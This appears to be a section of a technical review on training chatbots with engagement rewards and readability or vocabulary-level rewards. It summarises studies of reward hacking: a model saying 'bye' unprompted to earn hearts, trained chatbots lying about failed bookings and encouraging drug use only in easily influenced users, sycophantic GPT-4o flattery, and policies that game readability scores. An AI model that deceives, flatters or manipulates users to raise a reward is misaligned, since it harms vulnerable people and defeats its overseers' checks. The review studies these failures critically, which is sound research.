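The recruitment chatbot's owners could judge it by how many candidates left their contact details. Companies with popular chatbots can also record how long people stay, whether they come back and which replies they mark with a heart. This data costs almost nothing to collect, and a company can use it instead of human labels to train a reward model.

### How behaviour becomes a label

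A program can label a chatbot's replies without anyone reading them. Suppose the chatbot replies five times in a session and the user leaves after the fifth reply. The simplest rule labels the first four replies 1, because the user answered them, and the last one 0. A reward model then learns to predict the label from the conversation so far and the reply. The usual loss is

$$-s \log p - (1-s) \log (1-p)$$

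Here $s$ is the label and $p$ is the predicted probability that $s$ is 1. If the reward model predicts an 80% chance that the user will answer, the loss is 0.22 if the user answers and 1.61 if not.

The same action can have very different reasons:

| What the user did | What developers hope it means | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sent another message | The reply was interesting | The reply was confusing or annoying |
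| Didn't ask for a new version of the reply | The reply was good enough | The user had lost interest |
| Left a heart | The reply was helpful or kind | The user was saying goodbye |
| Came back the next day | The chatbot is useful | The problem isn't solved, or the user is lonely |

Session length and return visits are hard to use as labels because so much happens between the reply and the outcome. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a single reply could be used to predict if the user would write many more messages in the session. The best classifier was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting whether the user would answer at all was easier, at 67.8%. Developers therefore mostly train on the user's next action and check afterwards whether sessions got longer or more people returned.

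### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used the app's logs to train small reward models. They applied these models through best-of-n sampling with four candidate replies, leaving the chatbot's weights unchanged.

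The team compared three labels. The first was 1 if the conversation continued, the second if the user didn't ask for a new version of the reply, and the third only if both were true. For 30 days, a separate group of new users for each label used the chatbot with a reward model trained on that label, and another group used it without a reward model. The table shows changes relative to that last group. Retention is the share of new users still chatting on day 30.

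| Label | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| No new version requested | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the combined label's lead over the second label could be due to chance, but its lead over the first is harder to attribute to chance. The figures are relative changes, so if 10% of new users would normally have been chatting on day 30, a 30.3% rise would make that 13%.

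One explanation is that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding exciting ones. The app's star ratings fit this. Users gave four stars, the highest mark, to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings barely changed conversation length (+1.2%, ±2.5 points), while one that predicted at least three stars raised it by 9.8%.

Conversation length also depends on more than what the chatbot writes. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to each reply, conversations became 3% shorter. None of their metrics measures whether the chosen replies were true, kind or safe.

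Pang and colleagues did look at the replies. They worked with 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, Meta's public online chatbot, and trained a classifier for each kind of user reaction. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies, and the classifier selected one. Crowd workers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and the researchers used GPT-3.5 to check them for unwanted traits. Its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

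| Reaction used as the label | Preferred new reply / ordinary reply | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeking information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User answers | 32.0% / 33.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | 43.0% / 31.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| User's answer is positive | 38.0% / 31.5% | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
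| User's answer is joyful | 36.5% / 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

The last two labels also required an answer of at least five words.

Selecting for replies that got any answer didn't improve them, and it seems to have made more of them controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies provoke people into responding. The percentages appear to come from about 200 replies per version, so the rise from 17% to 24.5% is only borderline evidence, while the halving with the joy label is stronger evidence.

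Selecting for long answers gave the largest lead in the comparisons. This label is also the closest to I-CONECT's aim of letting the participant do most of the talking, so the result is promising for that protocol, though people can also write 20 words because they are angry.

### A reward for hearts

Users of Meta's AI assistant can mark a reply with a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts from a million examples. They raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% in this data so that the model had enough of them to learn from.

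The reward model was very good at predicting how hearts would change when real users tried a version of the assistant. Across ten versions that had not been trained to get hearts, the average predicted score of each version's replies to 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts.

They then used the same score as a reward. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward. They repeatedly trained each version on the best of four replies, with a KL penalty. Each version then answered about a million prompts from real users.

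| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A million replies received about 1,000 hearts before the change, 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's increase is 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may have sent several.

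The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions. This may be partly because people rarely give hearts to refusals, even when refusing is right, so the reward model learned to score refusals lower. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

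People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. As a result, the aggressive version started saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. In one conversation the user typed gibberish several times, and the chatbot wished them a fantastic day and said "bye" after each message.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But "bye" had already become almost three times as common in the moderate version, and both versions asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. That would be a serious fault in a chatbot like A-CONECT, which is meant to get people talking. The chatbot also got better at earning hearts by closing conversations, which is an odd result for an engagement reward.

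### Meta's engagement loop

A second Meta team made engagement its stated goal but relied less on user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Other models predicted user behaviour, such as whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

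The team tested each of the eight versions released after the public launch for a week against the version then in use. They measured two things. Breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user was active:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{periods in which user } i \text{ was active}}{\text{periods in the test}}$$

Depth is the average amount of activity among people who used the characters at all. If four people have the app for a week and two of them chat on all seven days, breadth is 0.5, and depth depends only on how much those two chatted.

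Seven of the eight versions raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the gains came from new features rather than better conversation. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%. The next version, which added unprompted pictures from the chatbot and some other improvements, raised it by another 2.1%.

The exception was version 12, where breadth hardly moved and depth fell by 2.9%. In offline tests, a reward model trained on user conversations had rated version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. A reward model trained on internal conversations had rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the first reward model. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two models' win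 rates, as a warning.

They also decided against using predicted user behaviour directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, for reasons that match what happened with hearts:

- People often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the reward favours long answers over asking what the user meant.
- They tend to react at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging pleasantries, so the reward favours flattery.
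- Reactions are more common in some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, so a reward model can score well by recognising the kind of conversation.
- A user who is already happy may reward a poor reply, because the good mood came from earlier ones.

In the end the team used only two of these predictions, for continuing and for a thumbs-up, to help choose replies for the training data. This is a more cautious use of the same information, and the later versions improved engagement again.

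The focus on engagement seems to have weakened the model's performance on other tasks. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from. On a programming test, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0% for the Llama model. That may be acceptable in a chatbot for entertainment. But engagement and rule-following can improve together. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, probably because the team had annotators mark and correct such violations.

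### Manipulation in simulated conversations

Needless goodbyes are harmless, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for harmful behavior in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations of one or two turns, another language model rated them as the user might, and training made highly rated replies more likely.

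In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings if the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot claimed the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of travelling. In a therapy setting, users wanted to take drugs or steal, and liked being encouraged. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds, although the original model had almost never done so.

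The team then made only some of the therapy users easy to influence, while the others gave good ratings to sensible advice. Even when just 2% were easy to influence, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. An average over all users would barely show this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect it.

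The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

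The main objection is that Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so it's no surprise that the chatbot learned it. The experiments can't show how often real people would give such ratings, but they do show that a few people may be enough for the chatbot to learn bad behaviour, because it can treat them differently from everyone else. This matters a great deal for a chatbot meant for patients, since many people with cognitive impairment or in a mental health crisis may be easy to influence.

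El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied persuasion instead of conversation. Two small models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between two texts. The models then trained on the winning texts and, in one version of the method, also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows how often GPT-4o found problems before and after this second kind of training:

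| Problem | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The best-known figure from this work is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The disinformation figure is for Qwen3, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in a test set of 1,024. The increase is real, but Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter in the same task, and its posts also became more popular.

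Two other headline claims in the paper's abstract combine results from different runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama trained only on winning pitches, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from Llama trained on comments as well. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen3's rises in disinformation and populism. Most of the measured problems did increase, so the general finding still holds, but the increases were mostly small and didn't always occur with the largest gains in popularity.

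The persuasion also worked on real people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, and the participants chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, a reward based on user reactions contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

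OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, so exactly how much the new reward contributed isn't known. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

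Before release, automatic tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because users' reactions were positive. The A/B test was a weak check because the model had been trained to improve much the same kind of user reactions that the test measured.

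After the rollback, the company promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

Reports of harm go beyond that one weekend. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a New York Times investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The newspaper linked these cases to OpenAI's efforts to increase use. Case reports can't show how many of these crises a different reward would have prevented, but they make the simulated therapy users of Williams and colleagues seem less far-fetched.

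### The case for engagement

There is still a good argument for measuring engagement. A programme can't help people who stop taking part, so a chatbot that bored I-CONECT's participants after a fortnight would fail however well it followed the rest of the protocol. Users' behaviour also shows what they think of a chatbot when they use it at home, and a hired rater can't provide that information.

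The Chai experiment is the best evidence that training on engagement labels can bring users back, because the company randomly assigned users to versions and followed them for a month. But Chai sells entertainment, so getting users to return is close to being its goal, while in a clinical programme it is only a necessary step towards the goal.

Meta's evidence linking hearts to retention is weaker than it sounds. Han and colleagues found that when the share of replies a new user marked with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. This is a correlation, and people who like the assistant will naturally both leave hearts and return. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate of hearts, and the aggressive version raised that rate by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return,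 an increase that small would raise the odds by about 0.02% under the same relationship.

Hearts might still reflect a wider improvement that most users never mark with a heart. Measuring return visits in the same A/B test would show whether they do, but the published results are for hearts, not return visits.

The argument about taking part also supports a narrower measure than session length or daily use. I-CONECT's sessions lasted half an hour, and nothing in the trial suggests that three hours would have been better. A measure for such a programme could stop rising once somebody has had the planned number of sessions:

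$$\text{attendance} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\text{sessions attended}}{\text{sessions planned}}\right)$$

If four sessions are planned for the week, attending three scores 0.75 and attending four or more scores 1. The chatbot would gain nothing by keeping a lonely person talking all evening, but it could still gain by pressuring someone to attend the fourth session. Attendance also depends on things other than the chatbot, such as illness and family visits, so the score seems better suited to comparing finished versions of a chatbot than to rewarding individual replies.

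### Company statements and new laws

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the rollback, OpenAI said that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But the company still pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign of usefulness. That is also an engagement measure, and a person who depends on the chatbot would score well on it. OpenAI didn't say which of these measures, if any, it uses in training.

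Nie and colleagues at Meta define their goal for the company's AI characters as improving the breadth and depth of engagement. They report that their models are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics".

American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots, which hold ongoing, often personal conversations with users. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, the law centres on disclosure and safety measures, such as directing users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also recommend a break every three hours. *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that SB 243 lacks the stronger bans on manipulative engagement techniques that those two states have adopted.

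Those bans are in Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546, which take effect on 1 January 2027. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, Gluck (2026) describes both laws as extending regulation to engagement optimisation and design. Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors. *A View from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives examples that include imitating a romantic partner and asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them.

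Tobey, Carr and Atleson count twelve states that had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026 (*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws differ in which products they cover and what they require.

California went further on 10 September 2026, when its governor signed a set of bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). One of them, SB 1119, requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). In late October, New York also banned certain chatbot behaviours with children (ABC News, *New York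 enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

The restrictions described here concern what a chatbot does with its users, and most protect minors, so they do little for an isolated 80-year-old. They could still affect how developers train, because a chatbot rewarded for keeping people talking may learn a forbidden technique that nobody asked for. Romantic role-play is an obvious risk, since the increase in hearts at Meta was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

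## Vocabulary and reading level as the reward

Rules about vocabulary and reading level can be used to score the chatbot's own words, whereas engagement measures depend on what the user does. A protocol might include such rules if its users are learning a language or have trouble following long sentences.

A protocol could also aim for richer language from the user, which the chatbot can influence but not control. A person's vocabulary varies with schooling, health and the topic. The A-CONECT team used features such as word length to check that its simulated patients still resembled real ones. A policy rewarded for the variety of the user's words might learn to ask the user to name as many animals as possible, which would turn the conversation into a vocabulary test. The training studies below all score the model's words.

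### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety is the type–token ratio:

$$\text{type–token ratio} = \frac{\text{number of different words}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The ratio of different words to total words falls as a text grows, even when the writing is no less varied. "The dog saw the cat" has five words, four of them different, so it scores 0.8. Every further word raises the total, but it raises the count of different words only if it hasn't appeared before, and everyone keeps reusing words like "the" and "and". The number of different words tends to grow roughly as a power of the text's length. If it is $4N^{0.6}$ for a text of $N$ words, 100 words contain about 63 different ones and score 0.63, while 1,000 words contain about 252 and score 0.25.

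This makes the ratio a bad reward. A chatbot that answers "Yes" scores a perfect 1, so training would favour very short replies.

The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) corrects for most of the effect of text length. A program keeps a running type–token ratio, and each time the ratio falls to 0.72, it counts one segment and starts again from the next word. MTLD is the number of words divided by the number of segments, or the average number of words before repetition lowers the ratio to 0.72. An unfinished segment at the end counts as a fraction. If its ratio has fallen to 0.86, halfway from 1 to 0.72, it counts as half a segment. A 390-word text with six full segments and that half segment scores 390/6.5, or 60. The program then repeats the process backwards through the text and averages the two scores.

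MTLD removes the reward for brevity, but a list of unrelated rare words would still score extremely well.

### Graded word lists

Difficulty needs a different measure, and many studies use the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR). It has six levels of language proficiency, from A1 (beginner) through A2, B1, B2 and C1 to C2 (near-native). The English Vocabulary Profile assigns words and phrases to these levels, so a program can look up the level of each word in a reply.

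Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, turn such lists into a score:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{content words at or below the target level}}{\text{all content words}}$$

Content words exclude names and function words such as "the". A word missing from the list counts as too hard. Research on second-language reading suggests that people need to know 95–98% of the words in a text to read it fluently. Those figures include function words, so they can't serve directly as a pass mark for this score.

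The English Vocabulary Profile grades each meaning of a word separately, but *Aligning Sentence Simplification with ESL Learner's Proficiency for Language Acquisition* (Li, Arase and Crespi, 2025) gave each word the lowest of its levels, as did Jeong and colleagues. Suppose a list puts "run" at A1 for moving fast and at B2 for managing a company. "She runs a bank" then counts as beginner's English, although it uses the harder meaning. Training therefore doesn't discourage that meaning, and may even encourage it, because replacing "manages" with "runs" raises the score. If the policy is instead meant to use B-level words, it gets no reward for the B2 meaning of "run".

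Phrases cause a similar problem, because a beginner may know every word in "the plan fell through" and still not understand it. Jeong and colleagues reduced this problem in English by matching whole phrases before single words. Identifying the meaning of each word would require another model, which would introduce its own errors.

### The Flesch–Kincaid grade

Readability formulas don't need a word list. The best known estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

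$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) trace the Flesch-Kincaid formula, in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, to a 1943 dissertation by Rudolf Flesch, who fitted an early version to reading tests for children in grades 3 to 7. The current weights date from 1975 and come from 531 US Navy personnel, who read 18 passages from training manuals. People wrote all these passages, mostly without errors, and in such texts short sentences and short words usually go with easier reading. But a policy can produce short sentences and words without making the text easier to read.

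The sentence "The doctor will explain the results of your memory test on Thursday, so please bring your daughter and your medication" has 20 words and 30 syllables. Its grade is 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59, or about 9.9. The same words can be split into four pieces: "The doctor will explain the results. Of your memory test on Thursday. So please bring your daughter. And your medication." The average sentence length drops from 20 words to five, which lowers the grade by almost six years of schooling, to about 4.1.

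Tanprasert and Kauchak did much the same to the output of five simplification systems. For one system, inserting a full stop at a random place in every sentence lowered the grade from 5.0 to 1.4. Replacing the longest word in each sentence with "the" as well lowered it to 0.2. Damaging only a tenth of the sentences moved this system ahead of another that had started with a better grade.

Tanprasert and Kauchak also tracked SARI, a common measure that compares the words a system added, kept and deleted with those in a human simplification. The random full stops lowered SARI only from 0.363 to 0.361, so adding it to the grade would not have caught the trick. *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (2023) reports that both measures correlate only weakly with human judgements of simplicity. Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend dropping the grade as a measure of quality and reporting sentence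 length and similar statistics separately to help explain what a system does.

### What happened when readability became the reward

Developers have used readability formulas in training. *Keep it Simple* (2021) built the Flesch–Kincaid grade into its reward because it was easy to compute, and multiplied it by a separate score for simpler words. *RephQA* (2025) used readability as the reward in GRPO for answers to public health questions. The best version lowered the grade level by 41.4% on average and a score for professional jargon by 73.3%. But the answers often became less accurate, especially when the question asked for a fact or a suggestion, and accuracy matters more than readability in health advice.

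Adding a second reward for accuracy doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate from English, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A Llama model that was asked for easily readable Japanese learned to answer in simple English. The readability formula scored this 0.99, close to the maximum, because the output contained no difficult Japanese words.

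The cause was the same one that spoiled the weighted sum of A-CONECT scores, where the measure that varied most had the most influence. Readability varied more between candidate translations than accuracy did, so it dominated the total. Ichihara and colleagues' remedy is to standardise each reward separately, with the same formula that GRPO normally applies to the total, and then add the results. They also tried a simpler repair, a large penalty for any output in the wrong language. The table shows the results for Llama translating into Chinese, with GPT-4o mini judging each version against the untrained model:

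| Training | Output not in Chinese | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| Each reward standardised | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO, language penalty | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Each reward standardised, language penalty | 0.6% | 74.0% |

The penalty alone produced almost all of the improvement, but someone had to discover the shortcut before adding it. Standardising the rewards helped even without that knowledge. However, it gives every reward equal influence, which is wrong for a protocol where one item matters far more than another.

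SARI has its own shortcut. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, used it as a reward because Catalan has no measure that works without human reference texts. Their model often failed to stop writing, and the runaway text scored higher than the same text cut short, since a longer text happens to contain more of the reference's words. They therefore multiplied the reward by

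$$\exp\left(-4 \times \frac{\text{extra words}}{\text{words in the reference}}\right)$$

whenever an output was more than five words longer than the reference. A 30-word output with a 20-word reference keeps only 14% of its reward. They also penalised copying the original sentence. During training, the share of outputs that triggered the length penalty fell from almost half to 5% or less. On simplifications by experts, SARI rose only from 43.3 to 44.5, and nobody rated the texts.

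### Words for English learners

Malik and colleagues had already trained models towards CEFR levels in *From Tarzan to Tolkien* (2024), which Jeong and colleagues list among earlier uses of reinforcement learning to control difficulty. Fine-tuning and PPO made a small open model as good as GPT-4 at writing at a requested level.

Learners are thought to pick up words by seeing them often in text at or just above their level. Li and colleagues therefore trained the policy to simplify a sentence while using as many words as possible from the learner's own band, A, B or C. They trained a separate version of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, for each band.

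The method doesn't need pairs of hard and easy sentences. GPT-4 rewrote ordinary sentences in a convoluted style, and the policy was trained to simplify them. The reward had two parts. The first used the word lists to give 1 point for a word in the target band, 1.5 for a phrase, and −1 for anything above the band. The second was a reward model's score for the whole sentence. This model was trained on pairs drawn from about 10,000 sentences that experts had labelled by level, with the sentence at the target level treated as the preferred one. PPO then maximised a weighted sum of the two parts, with a KL penalty.

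With fixed points for each word, the policy soon found a few common words that scored and used little else. The team then made the points depend on how common a word had become:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p < 1/m \\ e^{-1.2\,p} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the word's share of all the list words in the policy's recent output, and $m$ is the number of entries in the list. A word that makes up a tenth of the matches still earns 0.89, while one that makes up half earns 0.55. The discount is therefore substantial only when a few words dominate the matches, which was the problem. With this change, training stayed stable and variety improved.

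The table compares each version with the original model. The last two columns come from three linguistics students, who judged 30 sentences per band from the trained versions:

| Band | Share of words from the band's list | Share of the list used | Meaning kept | Right level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.2% → 29.9% | 66.5% → 68.4% | 76% | 83% |
| B | 21.5% → 26.2% | 43.5% → 53.8% | 83% | 63% |
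| C | 4.1% → 18.9% | 17.2% → 36.5% | 80% | 60% |

The gains are large for C, moderate for B and small for A. The study measures variety by the share of each word list that the model uses. This share rises with the length of the text, because more text gives more chances to use each word, while the type–token ratio falls. The original model used 66.5% of the A list on this test set but only 18% on a second set with about a quarter as many sentences, so the shares are comparable only for similar amounts of similar text.

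The share of B-level words is a poor measure of quality on its own. An older model that the team trained on sentence pairs scored 27.5%, higher than the new policy, but the students found that it kept the meaning in only 13% of cases and that half of its sentences weren't fluent.

The students did not rate the original Phi-3 model, so their judgements can't show whether the training improved or damaged its writing. On the second test set, a language model graded both the original and the trained versions. Fluency and meaning improved for bands B and C, but for band A fluency fell from 0.83 to 0.72 and meaning from 0.81 to 0.71. In one example about colourless chemicals, the band A version wrote "They are hard to see color differences", which uses easy words but makes no sense.

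### Rewards for meaning and fluency

The reward in that study had no term for meaning and relied on the KL penalty to preserve it. Jeong and colleagues added explicit terms. They trained one Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to simplify Wikipedia passages in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, using GRPO and lists with 43,786 words in all. The reward combined three scores:

- the increase in vocabulary coverage over the original text, with double weight
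- meaning, for which a small model checked whether each original sentence implied its simplified version and the reverse, giving 1 for both directions, 0.5 for one and 0 for neither
- coherence, for which a larger language model compared the new text with the original

They then left out one score at a time. All figures are out of 100:

| Training | Coverage | Meaning | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
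| None | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| All three rewards | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Without the meaning reward | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| Without the coherence reward | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

The version with the least natural text had the highest coverage, and the version that lost the most meaning had the second highest. A developer who looked only at coverage would have picked one of these two. The experiment also shows that each extra reward protects only the quality it measures, since the version without the coherence reward kept its meaning score but its text was still poor.

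Even the full version produces some odd wording. In a beginner's biography of the astronaut Judith Resnik, the accident that killed her became "the Space Shuttle Challenger problem", presumably because "disaster" was too advanced. For the two easiest English levels, coverage reached 67% after training, compared with 50% before training and 52% for GPT-5.2 with a prompt and no reasoning. Newer models may do better without training. All these results come from automatic measures, and no person rated the texts.

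### Aiming for a level

Coverage penalizes words above the target level but not words that are too easy. A text for advanced readers gets the maximum score even if it consists entirely of beginner's words, so the reward doesn't encourage the policy to use harder ones. This may be part of why the trained model sometimes wrote the same Korean sentence for the easiest and the hardest level.

Rewarding text for being "as simple as possible" has the same fault in a stronger form, because the reward keeps rising after the text is simple enough. The lowest possible Flesch–Kincaid grade, −3.4, goes to text made up entirely of one-word, one-syllable sentences, which is simpler than any reader needs. Setting a target removes the reward for simplifying further, which weakens the incentive to sacrifice meaning or grammar for a better score.

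*Speaking at the Right Level* (2025) used such a target when training models to answer health misinformation. The reward was highest within a range of Flesch Reading Ease, a related formula on which higher scores mean easier text. For readers with low health literacy the range was 80 to 100. One curve with this shape is

$$\sigma(x - 80) \times \sigma(100 - x)$$

where $x$ is the reading ease and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. It gives almost 1 at 90, 0.5 at 80 and practically nothing at 110. This reward made up half the total, and GPT-4o mini's estimate of how well the answer met users' expectations made up the other half.

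The best evidence on targets comes from Mustakova and Sorokin (2026), in *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*. They trained YandexGPT, a model with 8 billion parameters, to rewrite advanced Russian texts at A1, A2 or B1. For each text and level, the model wrote up to seven candidates, and a scorer estimated their difficulty on a continuous scale. The team tried fine-tuning on the best candidate alone, which helped modestly. Training with DPO on pairs of better and worse candidates worked much better, but the results depended heavily on how they chose the pairs. The table shows how often the scorer placed rewritten science texts at the requested level:

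| How the pairs were chosen | A1 | A2 | B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.5% | 50.5% | 73.7% |
| Closest to the middle of the level beats furthest away | 8.8% | 46.8% | 73.9% |
| For A1 the simplest wins, for B1 the hardest | 73.1% | 71.8% | 9.8% |
| As above, but B1's losers are a mix of too easy and too hard | 73.4% | 66.8% | 59.0% |
| As above, with science texts added to the training data | 100% | 96.0% | 81.1% |

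Always choosing the hardest candidate for B1 taught the model to overshoot, and accuracy collapsed. Including rejected candidates on both sides of the target recovered most of the lost accuracy, but preferring the candidate closest to the target did not help. Mustakova and Sorokin think those pairs gave the model no clear direction. That explanation seems incomplete, because they chose the A2 pairs the same way in two of the runs that worked.

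A1 is the lowest level, so it is the only one where hitting the target means writing as simply as possible. The final model got 100% from the scorer there, but three native speakers with a background in linguistics gave its A1 texts between 3.1 and 3.3 out of 5 for fluency and 3.5 for keeping the content. Nearly all their averages for A2 and B1 were above 4.7. The average A1 sentence had 3.5 words, compared with 17.8 in the originals. One source text explains that developers built houses close together because land in the city was expensive. The A1 version begins "The city is expensive. The houses are close together," which omits both the land and the reason.

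Across all levels and both kinds of text, the scorer rated 87% of the final model's output as being at the right level. One annotator who checked the grammar of 60 texts agreed on 75% of them. The 87% figure is probably too high, because the same scorer had chosen the training pairs. The scorer was trained to imitate another program's ratings, and its estimates were off by half a level on average.

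A target limits how far a policy will push a bad measure, but it doesn't improve the measure. For example, the four fragments about the doctor's appointment almost exactly meet a grade 4 target.

### Do learners understand it?

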